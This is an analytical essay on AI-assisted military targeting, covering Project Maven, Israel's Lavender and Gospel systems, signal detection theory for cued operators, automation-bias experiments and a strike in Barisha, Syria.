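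The software then cuts the list off, either at a minimum priority or after a fixed number of entries. People never see the objects below the cutoff, so they make no decision about them. A fixed number keeps the workload steady, but whether an object makes the list then depends on what else the sensors found. If the list always holds 50 entries, the farm truck, with the same score, may be left off on a day with heavy enemy traffic and appear near the top on a quiet one. With a minimum priority, the list grows and shrinks with the number of detections, and a commander who wants more targets can get them by lowering the minimum.

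### How an entry becomes a nomination

An analyst who nominates an entry should include the object's position and its likely error, the picture and when it was taken, any other evidence, what stands nearby, and their own name. US doctrine has long separated two checks at this point. In vetting, intelligence staff test whether the evidence supports the identification. In validation, staff check the target against the commander's aims, the law, the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force), and a list of places that troops must not strike, such as hospitals.

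Uncertainty tends to get lost as a nomination moves up for approval. An analyst sees "possible launcher, 0.55" but writes "launcher" in the nomination's title, which is what the commander reads. In the truck example, the commander might receive "military truck, two drones, 98 per cent", which sounds like two independent confirmations. To learn that both drones saw the same tarpaulin, he would have to ask someone who knows, if that person is still reachable.

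### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System (MSS). The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes one case in which five people watched a screen all day and still missed a lot.

Google supplied early technology for Project Maven. CSIS dates its withdrawal to 2018, after employees protested. However, Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book on the project, says the company declined to renew its contract and did not exactly drop out. The project's chief, a Marine colonel named Drew Cukor, had wanted Google to build a map of the battlefield, but he took the idea to Palantir instead. On his map, a user would click a white dot, take its coordinates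 and aim a weapon at them. The map would do more than sort video, and Manson writes that Cukor and his backers meant from the start to use AI for targeting.

"Maven" now refers to a wider program that includes the vision detectors, and MSS is the Palantir platform that shows their output on a map along with much other information. CSIS, drawing on Manson's book, reports that the command responsible for the Middle East connected 179 data sources to MSS in 2024. These include drone video, radar, satellite images and intercepted signals. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. Cukor said in March 2026 that before such software, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

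Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, interviewed soldiers and contractors who developed MSS with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and watched one of their exercises. Her account, the one from CSIS and a public demonstration in March 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, suggest roughly this sequence:

1. A detector marks an object, which appears in a yellow box on the user's screen.
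2. An analyst checks the label against the picture and other sources.
3. The analyst moves the detection into a shared workflow as a possible target.
4. Staff remove targets that would be unlawful or invalid and put the rest in order of priority.
5. The software proposes and ranks weapons for the strike, by time to reach the target, distance and fuel.
6. The chain of command approves or refuses the strike, and a firing unit carries it out.
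7. Analysts examine the damage and store their assessment in the system.

Stanley described the third step as "left click, right click, left click", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). He said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Those hand-offs were slow and gave people chances to introduce errors, as Probasco points out, but they presumably also gave several people a chance to notice errors.

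MSS therefore does more than the software over the country road. It ranks weapons as well as objects, and a user can send the strike order through it, though a person still has to give that order. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official similarly distinguishes between a platform that generates targets for people to review and one from which a force directly commands its strikes. The official thought MSS could move from the first role towards the second.

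### Language models in Maven

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. In MSS, language models let users ask questions in ordinary sentences and search documents. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that they can also process thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns over time. Manson told Bateman that in the Iran war the language models were speeding up the steps towards a decision, not finding targets by computer vision.

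A language model that doesn't process the image can't put a box around the wrong vehicle, but it may describe a doubtful detection as if it were certain. If the summary reads "a launcher has moved north twice this week", the reader needs to know that the launcher detection had a confidence score of 0.55 each time, and that the software may have merged sightings of different vehicles.

It is unclear which model MSS will use in future. After Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. CSIS notes that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but cannot say which, if any, will be used in MSS.

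### Two programs of record

Some accounts say that Maven became a program of record (an approved program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget) in 2023, and others say 2026. Both dates are right because the accounts refer to different programs.

The first is NGA Maven, which belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and produces the computer-vision models. *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (Defense Daily, 2023) reports that the agency made it a program of record effective 7 November 2023. The second is MSS, the Palantir platform. On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make it a program of record by the end of September and to move its oversight to the Pentagon's AI office. It is not publicly clear whether they finished on time. Use of the platform has kept growing. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*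 (Terrill, 2026) reports that an agreement of 1 October opened it to every Marine command, including the reserves.

Feinberg wrote that the new status would create "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management". It may do so for the platform, but Manson told DefenseScoop that, as she read the memo, nothing would change for the agency's own Maven. If a detector mislabels a truck and the platform then ranks it first, two offices would have to explain the result.

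### What the throughput figures count

Reports about Maven's speed often quote the same few numbers for different things. These are the main ones, each from the source closest to it:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100, then 1,000, then 5,000 a day | Targets that the US was able to hit, according to an unnamed official of the geospatial agency | Manson |
| About 20 people instead of more than 2,000 | Staff of a targeting cell in Army exercises, compared with one in the 2003 Iraq war | Probasco |
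| 1,000 an hour | The Army's goal for decisions, including decisions to dismiss a target | Probasco |
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck at the start of the 2026 war with Iran | CSIS |
| More than 2,000 in 96 hours | Targets that officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb in Iran | Terrill |

The official credited computer vision with the rise to 1,000 and language models with the rise to 5,000. Both figures describe capacity, not the number of strikes or of nominations that people reviewed. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives the same numbers as targets that the system could "process", which could include targets that staff examined and rejected. The book excerpt uses "hit" instead, and is the better source because Manson interviewed the official.

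The public strike counts from Iran are much lower than 5,000 a day. If US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day and about 2,000 in four days, they averaged some 330 a day over the last three. Manson told Bateman that the total had reached about 6,000 after ten days, or 600 a day. Planners probably chose many of the first day's targets before the war, so even that figure is a poor measure of how fast the software finds new ones. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said the 1,000 strikes did not have to result from AI, although Central Command has said AI cut some processes from days or hours to seconds.

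The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is about efficiency. The corps matched the performance of the Iraq war cell, which many experts regard as the most efficient in US history, but it did so in exercises, where the targets were simulated or built for practice. A small staff with good software may well make fewer mistakes than a large one that passes printouts around, but Probasco gives no error rate for either cell, so the comparison doesn't show whether it does.

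### Minutes per target

These rates could leave little time for human review. Suppose 20 people review targets for 12 hours a day each, without breaks, and one person reviews each target. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes a day. That is about 14 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day, and just under three minutes at 5,000.

The number of reviewers is an assumption based on the size of the exercise cell. A real war would involve many more people, and 200 reviewers would have ten times as long for each target. Other assumptions in the calculation overstate the time available. If two people must agree on each target, the time halves. Reviewers also spend time on marks they reject. If only one mark in four is a valid target, they must look at 4,000 marks to approve 1,000 targets, which leaves 3.6 minutes per mark. At 5,000 targets a day, they would have 43 seconds per mark.

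The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is faster still. Twenty people would each have to make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. That may be enough time to dismiss an obvious bus. But the operator watching the country road followed the truck for a minute and still mistook irrigation pipe for something military, and she had not yet checked who lived nearby.

An average also doesn't show how people divide their time among targets. Staff could review tanks in open desert quickly and spend an hour on a truck in a village if the software sent the hard cases to people with time for them. Ranking targets by value and confidence doesn't do that. GZERO Media recounts Manson's description of an Army artillery targeter who had been sceptical of the software and later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why it had flagged each target.

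### A gunnery aid and Ukrainian video analysis

In 2019 the US Army asked companies to help it build the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, or ATLAS, for the crews of armoured vehicles. The software searches the vehicle's sensor feeds, points out possible targets and helps to aim the gun, and a crew member decides whether to fire. The Army wanted crews to acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than they could by hand. After news reports about AI-powered tanks, the Army added a statement that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy still applied.

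A gunner under fire has no vetting staff or lawyer to consult. He may see two or three candidates and have seconds to choose, so the first one on the screen matters more to him than to an analyst with a list of 50. ATLAS would most likely count as a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive because its software is part of an armed vehicle.

Ukraine uses similar detectors on a national scale. Its defence ministry has said that a program called Avengers, which searches video from drones and fixed cameras, marks up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. This is a count of detections, presumably with many repeat sightings of the same vehicle, and can't be compared with Maven's count of targets. Another Ukrainian system, OCHI, gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Commanders can use it to see a wide stretch of the front, and developers can use the recordings to train new models.

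Americans also marked objects for Ukraine. Early in the Russian invasion, according to Manson's interview with Bateman, the 18th Airborne Corps helped run a targeting cell in Europe, where the algorithms at first performed badly with snow and tanks. Staff gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight. They passed the results to the Ukrainians, who sometimes acted within seconds. Staff called these results "points of information" because the term stopped just short of the legal definition of a target, which meant that, at least on paper, the Ukrainians who fired also nominated the targets.

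### Lists that start from records

Two Israeli systems, the Gospel and Lavender, are often discussed alongside Maven, but they reportedly work from different material. Most public knowledge of them comes from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers that the magazine +972 published in 2023 and 2024. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Israel's former military chief Aviv Kochavi said that it produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, compared with the 50 a year that analysts had once produced. According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on records such as phone use, changes of address and membership of chat groups.

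Lavender shows how a cut-off affects who becomes a target. The officers said that it marked up to 37,000 people at its peak. One explained that the number changed all the time because it depended on where commanders set the cut-off for who counted as a Hamas operative. A person could therefore be a target one week and not the next without any change in their records.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denies that it is a list of people to attack, and says that analysts must examine each target independently. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review of reported uses in the United States, Ukraine and Israel, cautions that without privileged access it is hard to establish what part such a system played in a given attack.

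If the officers are right, checking Lavender's output was a different task from checking a box on a video feed. The operator watching the country road could zoom in on the truck, and a sharper picture might have shown her the pipe. But a picture can't show whether someone belongs to a militant group. An officer who doubted a person's rating would have had to go back through the phone records and contacts behind it, and ask whether a militant's cousin or neighbour would have had similar ones.

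## How a machine's highlight changes what the operator sees and decides

The operator watching the country road looks at the truck because a box has drawn her eye to it, and she reads the label before she has judged for herself what the truck is. The highlight can help her find things, but it can also make her more inclined to believe the highlight is correct. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, provides separate measures of these two effects.

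### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose every object the operator examines gives her some amount of evidence that it is a target. A long shape under a tarpaulin gives her more than a hay bale does. Real targets give more evidence on average than harmless objects, but the amounts overlap, so she will make mistakes however much evidence she requires. Her sensitivity is the distance between the two averages. Her criterion is the amount of evidence she requires to call an object a target.

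Researchers calculate both from her hit rate H, the share of real targets that she calls targets, and her false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless objects that she calls targets. See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, a US Air Force study of radar images, set out the formulas. In the usual notation they are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

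Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Sensitivity is written d′ (pronounced "d-prime") and the criterion is written c. An operator who confirms 90 per cent of real targets and 10 per cent of harmless objects has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. If she becomes more willing to say "target" but sees no better, she might confirm 97 per cent of real targets and 25 per cent of harmless objects. Her d′ is still 2.56, but her c has fallen to about −0.6.

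A cue can raise the operator's sensitivity by getting her to zoom in on something she would have passed over. It can also lower her criterion, because she expects to see a target. The two effects look the same on a list of approved targets, since both add real launchers to it.

The theory also gives the best place for the criterion:

β = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

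In this formula, p is the probability, before the operator looks at the object, that it is a target. She should call it a target only if what she sees is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from a harmless object. She needs stronger evidence when targets are rarer.

### What a cue does to the odds

A cue changes p. In the earlier search for 50 launchers among 100,000 objects, the software marked 45 launchers and about 1,000 harmless objects. If all the values and costs are equal, the second bracket is 1 and β depends only on p:

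| Object in front of the operator | Chance that it is a launcher | β |
|---|---|---|
| Any object, before the software has searched | 50 in 100,000 | about 2,000 |
| An object that the software marked | 45 in 1,045 | about 22 |
| An object that the software did not mark | 5 in 98,955 | about 20,000 |

An operator who understands the software should therefore accept marked objects on much weaker evidence than before, and demand ten times stronger evidence for unmarked ones. Treating the two differently is bias only if she overestimates how often a mark is right.

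The truck shows how large that mistake can be. If the operator reads the score of 0.87 as an 87 per cent probability that the truck is military, her β is 0.13 ÷ 0.87, or 0.15. She will then agree with the label even if what she sees is six times as likely to come from a civilian truck. But the true probability on that road was about 6 per cent, which gives a β of about 15, so she should have agreed only if what she saw was about 15 times as likely to come from a military truck. A long shape under a tarpaulin was much weaker evidence than that.

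The formula also assumes that she brings evidence the software did not already use. When she looks at the same pixels, she partly counts the same evidence twice.

The second bracket contains the values, which no measurement can supply. If a commander holds that attacking a harmless vehicle is ten times as bad as missing a launcher, and gives no credit for correct decisions, β for a marked object rises from 22 to about 220. An operator has to apply some such ratio even if no one has told her which one, and she may well give most weight to the mistake that would harm her own unit.

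### How much a human check adds

If the operator judges each of the 1,045 marks on its merits, confirming 90 per cent of the true ones and rejecting 90 per cent of the false ones, she approves about 40 launchers and 100 harmless objects. This raises the precision from about 4 per cent to about 29 per cent. If she accepts every mark, the precision stays at about 4 per cent, even though a person has approved all of them.

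If the operator examines half of the marks, picked at random, and accepts the rest unchecked, she passes on about 43 launchers and 550 harmless objects, a precision of 7 per cent. This is only about an eighth of the improvement she would get from examining every mark, because the unexamined half contains some 500 false marks.

She could also become more cautious without any change in her ability to tell launchers from harmless objects. With a d′ of 2.56 and the β of 22 from the table, her best c is about 1.2. She would then pass along about 24 launchers and only six harmless objects, a precision of 79 per cent, but reject 21 real launchers that the software had found.

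These figures are based on the assumption that her judgement is independent of the mark. Psychologists distinguish two ways it may depend on the mark. A person may act on a wrong cue, as happened with the farm truck, which is called an error of commission. She may also fail to act because no cue appeared, for example if a launcher stood unmarked in the next field and she never looked there, which is called an error of omission.

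### Radar images with four boxes

See and colleagues asked twelve volunteers to find a Scud missile launcher in radar images. None of them had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in similar studies. Every image contained the launcher, a truck that resembled it and a communications van. Each volunteer saw 180 images twice, once plain and once with four cue boxes placed by a detection program. They could click on any object, boxed or not, and they then rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

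The volunteers found the launcher in 79 per cent of the images, with or without boxes. Their sensitivity was also the same, and they took about five and a half seconds either way. But the boxes raised their average confidence from 4.1 to 4.4 without making them more accurate, which is a reason for a commander to be careful about relying on how certain an operator says she is.

The average may hide larger effects. In a third of the boxed images, all four boxes sat on the background, and volunteers found the launcher in 71 per cent of those images, compared with 88 per cent of the images where boxes covered all three vehicles. See and colleagues conclude that when every cue is false, people do worse than with no cues at all.

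The result is plausible, but the two figures come from different sets of images. The unaided figure of 79 per cent covers all 180 images, while the 71 per cent covers only the 60 in which the program had found none of the vehicles. Those 60 may also be harder for a person. The fair test would compare the 71 per cent with the unaided figure for the same 60 images.

Experiments from the 1980s suggest that occasional false marks do little harm, but that frequent ones cancel the benefit. In a 1986 study of radar displays, people working alone picked out the right target with a probability of 0.67. With software that added no false marks, the probability rose to 0.93. It was 0.90 with one false mark per image, and 0.67 again with three. In a 1980 study, observers complained that more than four false marks were distracting, but also that too few were disconcerting.

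### Gunners with unreliable alerts

Operators depend more on alerts when they have other work to do. In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen and Terrence (2008) had 24 students play the gunner of an armoured vehicle while they also ran a ground robot and answered questions over a speaker. In each 15-minute drive, the students had to shoot ten hostile figures and report ten civilians. A red dot on the screen and a vibrating belt pointed them towards the hostile figures only.

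Half of the students had an alert system prone to false alarms, which signalled all ten enemies but also gave eight false alerts (100 per cent recall, 56 per cent precision). The other half had a system prone to misses, which signalled two of the ten enemies and gave no false alerts (20 per cent recall, 100 per cent precision). Each system was right on 12 of 20 occasions, so Chen and Terrence rated both as 60 per cent reliable, and a buyer who knew only that figure could not have told them apart.

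Whether false alarms or misses did more harm depended on the student. Students who rated themselves as good at controlling their attention did worse with the false alarms, apparently because they stopped acting on alerts. Those who rated themselves as poor at it did worse with the misses. They seemed to wait for alerts that never came, and this tendency looked stronger when the robot needed more attention, though the group was too small to confirm that statistically. Both types of student reported similar trust in the system, so a trust questionnaire would not have predicted who over-relied on it.

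The students were not gunners, and with twelve in each group the results are tentative. But in an experiment the year before, Chen and Terrence had found a problem even when the cues were always right. Participants spotted more of the enemies and did better at their other tasks, but they noticed significantly fewer of the civilians, whom the system did not mark. This was probably because they relied on the alerts and spent less time looking at the scene.

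A commander judging proportionality needs to know about these unmarked people. If the operator watching the country road looks from one highlighted box to the next, she may identify every vehicle correctly and still miss the family in the yard.

Chen and Terrence also cite Wickens and Dixon's 2005 review of experiments, which found that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability fell below about 70 per cent. The figure is a rough guide for someone who must split her attention between an alarm and another task. It doesn't apply directly to a search of satellite images, where marks can save time even when most of them are false.

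### Soldiers with highlights in a headset

A later Army experiment did not find most of these effects. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), Gardony and colleagues put soldiers at a virtual reality checkpoint, where a figure in camouflage walked towards them among civilians. The soldiers had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether he was a friend or an enemy, and shoot him or let him pass. At the same time, they had to report if a civilian appeared at a window. The analysis covered 40 men.

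Each soldier did the task under three conditions, with yellow boxes, a soft yellow glow or no highlights. The software highlighted the approaching figure every time but did not indicate whether the figure was friend or enemy. It also highlighted about a third of the civilians.

The highlights did not help the soldiers spot the figure sooner or identify him more accurately. They also did not clearly make the soldiers miss the civilian at the window, whom they reported about 88 per cent of the time. The one hint of harm came with the soft glow. Soldiers using it reported the civilian 81 per cent of the time when he appeared while they were looking at the approaching figure, against 90 per cent when his appearance did not depend on where they looked. The glow was meant to be the less distracting design, but the soldiers found it more frustrating than having no highlight.

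This is weak evidence that highlights are harmless. The figure could enter from only four places, the civilian fidgeted in one of four windows, and he appeared in most trials, so the soldiers knew where to look. Gardony and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that the false highlights may have taught the soldiers to ignore the cues.

Without any help from the software, the soldiers wrongly called 31 per cent of friendly figures enemies, but only 15 per cent of enemies friends. Pooled across all the camouflage patterns, that gives a criterion c of roughly −0.3, a lean towards shooting, although friends and enemies were equally common. A highlight that labels an object as hostile would therefore be shown to people who may already be inclined to call it an enemy.

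### A comparison from breast screening

Medical researchers have tested highlighted images on a much larger scale than any public military study. Cancers are rare in screening mammograms, as targets are in most landscapes, and doctors can learn afterwards which women had cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI.

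The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists also had the software's output as decision support. The first analysis covered 80,033 participants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and a false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent in both groups.

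Later results are stronger. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without it. AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. The latest analysis found 12 per cent fewer interval cancers in the AI group. These cancers come to light between screenings and include those that the readers missed. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was no worse, and it met that test.

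So people can do better with a machine's marks than without them, but it is unclear how far this applies to the drone operator. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of the marks, because the software also decided which images got a second reader. In addition, a woman whom the radiologists recall has further tests before anyone operates on her, and hospitals find out about many of their mistakes. After a strike on a vehicle, nobody may ever find out what was under the tarpaulin, in which case neither the operator nor the engineers learn from the error.

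### Who follows wrong advice

While the cueing experiments tested how people search, other studies test whether people change a judgement they have already made. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. In China and Russia, they surveyed only people in cities.

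Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In the five harder rounds, one of the features was hidden. Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, which might be wrong, from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Some had read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that testing was still under way.

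People were more likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as well tested. Those with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards distrust. Over-reliance was greatest among people who knew a little about AI and declined among those who knew more. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer for themselves. The cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

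Those percentages understate the risk because the totals seem to include all the easier rounds with AI advice, even those in which the advice was correct. In a separate analysis of only the rounds with wrong AI advice, the probability of following it was 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets. Cadets thus followed wrong advice about one time in twelve when they could have identified the aircraft from the picture.

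The paper also reports how often people changed their answers at all, whether or not the advice was right. It gives two sets of rates, and in both the cadets switched much less often than the public. In a table of descriptive statistics covering all the rounds with a recommendation, easy and hard, the public switched 23 per cent of the time and the cadets 14 per cent. The comparison between types of adviser uses average rates of 11.6 per cent for the public and 6.5 per cent for the cadets. The paper describes these as switching rates without statistical controls, and does not explain why they are only about half as high.

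The rates by type of adviser suggest what moved the cadets:

| Adviser | Public switched | Cadets switched |
|---|---|---|
| Described as extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Described as still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| AI system | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |

The cadets paid attention to what they read about testing and made little distinction between a machine and a person. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. That interpretation is fair but limited, because the experimenters varied the accuracy of the advice at random and the cadets were responding to a sentence about testing that could have been false. A manufacturer's brochure might have the same effect on an officer who can't see the test results.

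Several features of the comparison limit what it can prove about soldiers. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI chatbots became familiar to millions of people in between. The cadets were volunteers from an introductory course who earned a little course credit, and they had not yet led troops in combat. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The groups still differed after the statistical analysis allowed for practice scores, but the analysis could not show that military training caused the difference.

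The task also leaves out much of what the operator over the road faces. Participants did not have to search for the aircraft, and a wrong answer would not kill anyone. They always gave their own answer first, whereas the software labels the truck before the operator forms a view. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission.

### When people reject a machine that is right

People can also trust a machine too little. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to reject a machine's output even when there is evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues classed about 45 per cent of trials in both groups as algorithm aversion. This figure probably far overstates distrust, because it seems to include people who had the right answer from the start and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot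 separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

In the best-known military example, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board the airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and made a wrong one of their own.

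The Navy's own inquiry described the failure a little differently. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported a descending fighter. On that account, the crew misread or misreported the system's correct data, rather than weighing a correct label and dismissing it.

In terms of signal detection, the crew's criterion had fallen very low, so they needed very little evidence to see an enemy. They were already in a battle and expected an attack, so an enemy aircraft seemed likely to them, and a fighter they missed might have sunk their ship. A unit that had just come under fire might discount a box labelled "civilian" over a vehicle in the same way.

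The Vincennes case complicates any simple warning against trusting computers. Training operators only to be sceptical may prevent some strikes on farm trucks but cause others, when the software correctly identifies a civilian vehicle and the operator overrules it. Operators need to adjust how much they rely on the software to how likely it is to be right about a particular object in particular conditions.

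Better software won't by itself make operators better at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 200 correct marks in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. Better software may still make fewer errors overall, but the operator will miss a larger share of them.

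### Remedies and the evidence for them

The operator could record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, so those experiments cannot show whether it helps. Some support comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-screening study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the examination went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than conventional reading.

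A drone operator needs the machine's marks to search, but a display could show her an empty box and hold back the label and score until she had entered her own identification. She would still get most of the help with searching, without the suggestion about what to see. No public experiment seems to have tried this with a targeting display.

Another sensor, or someone who knows the farm, should help more than a second look at the same picture, because either can supply evidence that the detector never had. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti to support designs that get people to question a machine's output and verify it separately. They also warn that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

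Extra detail on the screen has mixed effects. In a 1996 experiment that See and colleagues review, software showed people the three closest matches for each object it marked. This display produced the best results of any when the software was accurate and the worst when it gave many false alarms. In a follow-up study, the software showed one match with a confidence rating, and people did better than when unaided but took about 25 per cent longer.

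Riegler, Stewart and colleagues (1998), in *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration*, questioned four crew members who had tried target-recognition software on a radar aircraft. Three wanted a confidence rating next to each identification, and the crew also asked to be able to switch the software's markings on and off. The study recorded their opinions but did not measure whether they made fewer mistakes. It would be more useful to show how often marks with a given rating had proved correct in the same region, if anyone had checked, than to show the rating alone.

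Giving the operator more time may achieve little by itself. See and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which people had 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds to identify ships in thermal images, and the extra seconds made no difference to their accuracy. They had one still picture, and had probably already seen everything useful in it. The operator watched the truck for a full minute and was still wrong. She needed time to get more information, by waiting for a view from the side or asking another unit, for example. She could do neither in the 43 seconds per mark calculated earlier for a very fast campaign.

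The evidence that training helps is at most suggestive. The cadets had taken courses on AI and on decisions in war, and they followed wrong advice less often than the public, but they also differed from the public in many other ways. An experiment that randomly assigned soldiers to different kinds of training would be more convincing. Training could include practice on images where the software is known to fail, with the right answer shown immediately afterward, since operators seldom get that feedback in the field. It should also include cases where the software is right and the trainee's first impression is wrong.

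None of this helps an operator who cannot reject a mark. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a framework by Sterz and colleagues that sets four conditions for effective oversight. The person must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of herself (not exhausted, for instance) and intend to do the job properly. By that standard, an operator who can reject a mark with one click but must justify every rejection to an impatient superior is only partly free to intervene.

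Faas and colleagues also ran workshops in which people checked an AI system's grading of exam answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know what their job was, where the AI tended to fail and how their own work made a difference. The workshops produced advice on designing such jobs but did not test whether it reduces errors. Still, an army could easily show operators where a detector tends to fail by giving them its test results for snow, for pickup trucks and for the region they are watching.

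Kahn and colleagues point out that an operator who accepts a wrong highlight may have no bias at all if her headquarters has ordered staff to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants. She is following a procedure, and the error lies with the people who wrote it, so no interface or operator training can fix it.

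## What went wrong in strikes that a person approved

Armed forces seldom disclose what an operator had on the screen before a strike, so outsiders can trace few mistakes to a particular cue. Reporting published in 2026 links Project Maven to an attack on a vehicle in Syria, an air campaign in Somalia and the destruction of a school in Iran. People approved these strikes, but the errors arose at different stages. A detector can mark the wrong object, a record can be out of date, reviewers can overlook a mistake or never look for it, and a commander can approve an attack based on too little evidence.

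### A vehicle in Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha, where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, was hiding. A farm worker named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reconstructs what happened next for Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm in war. The Intercept, an American news site, published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The reported sequence is short:

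1. Most US surveillance was watching the compound, about 300 metres from the three men.
2. Maven's vision software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, as the men drove south through the village.
3. The ground commander called in an attack.
4. Helicopters arrived and the men came under fire. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand.

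Maven's role in the raid became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book on the project. Barakat gave his own account much earlier, speaking to the American broadcaster NPR within weeks of the raid.

If Manson is right, the mistake came at approval, since the detector marked a vehicle that was there. Detecting a vehicle is no evidence that the people inside are hostile, and by Barakat's account the commander attacked three men going home from work. In the invented example the software gave a farm truck a military label, but the published accounts of Barisha don't include the label, if there was one, or the confidence score.

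A second look at the same picture would probably not have helped, because farm workers and fighters look much the same in a vehicle at night. The commander needed other evidence, such as where the vehicle had come from or whether it was approaching his troops. Recorded video might have shown the men leaving the olive press, but most sensors were pointed at the compound, so there may have been no such recording. Shabibi's account omits the minutes between the detection and the order to attack, and anything the commander knew apart from the cue.

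The commander also had reasons to accept weak evidence. Fighters were more likely near that compound than on an ordinary road, and a carload of them could have killed his soldiers. Both reasons lower β, the strength of evidence he should have required, whether or not software found the vehicle.

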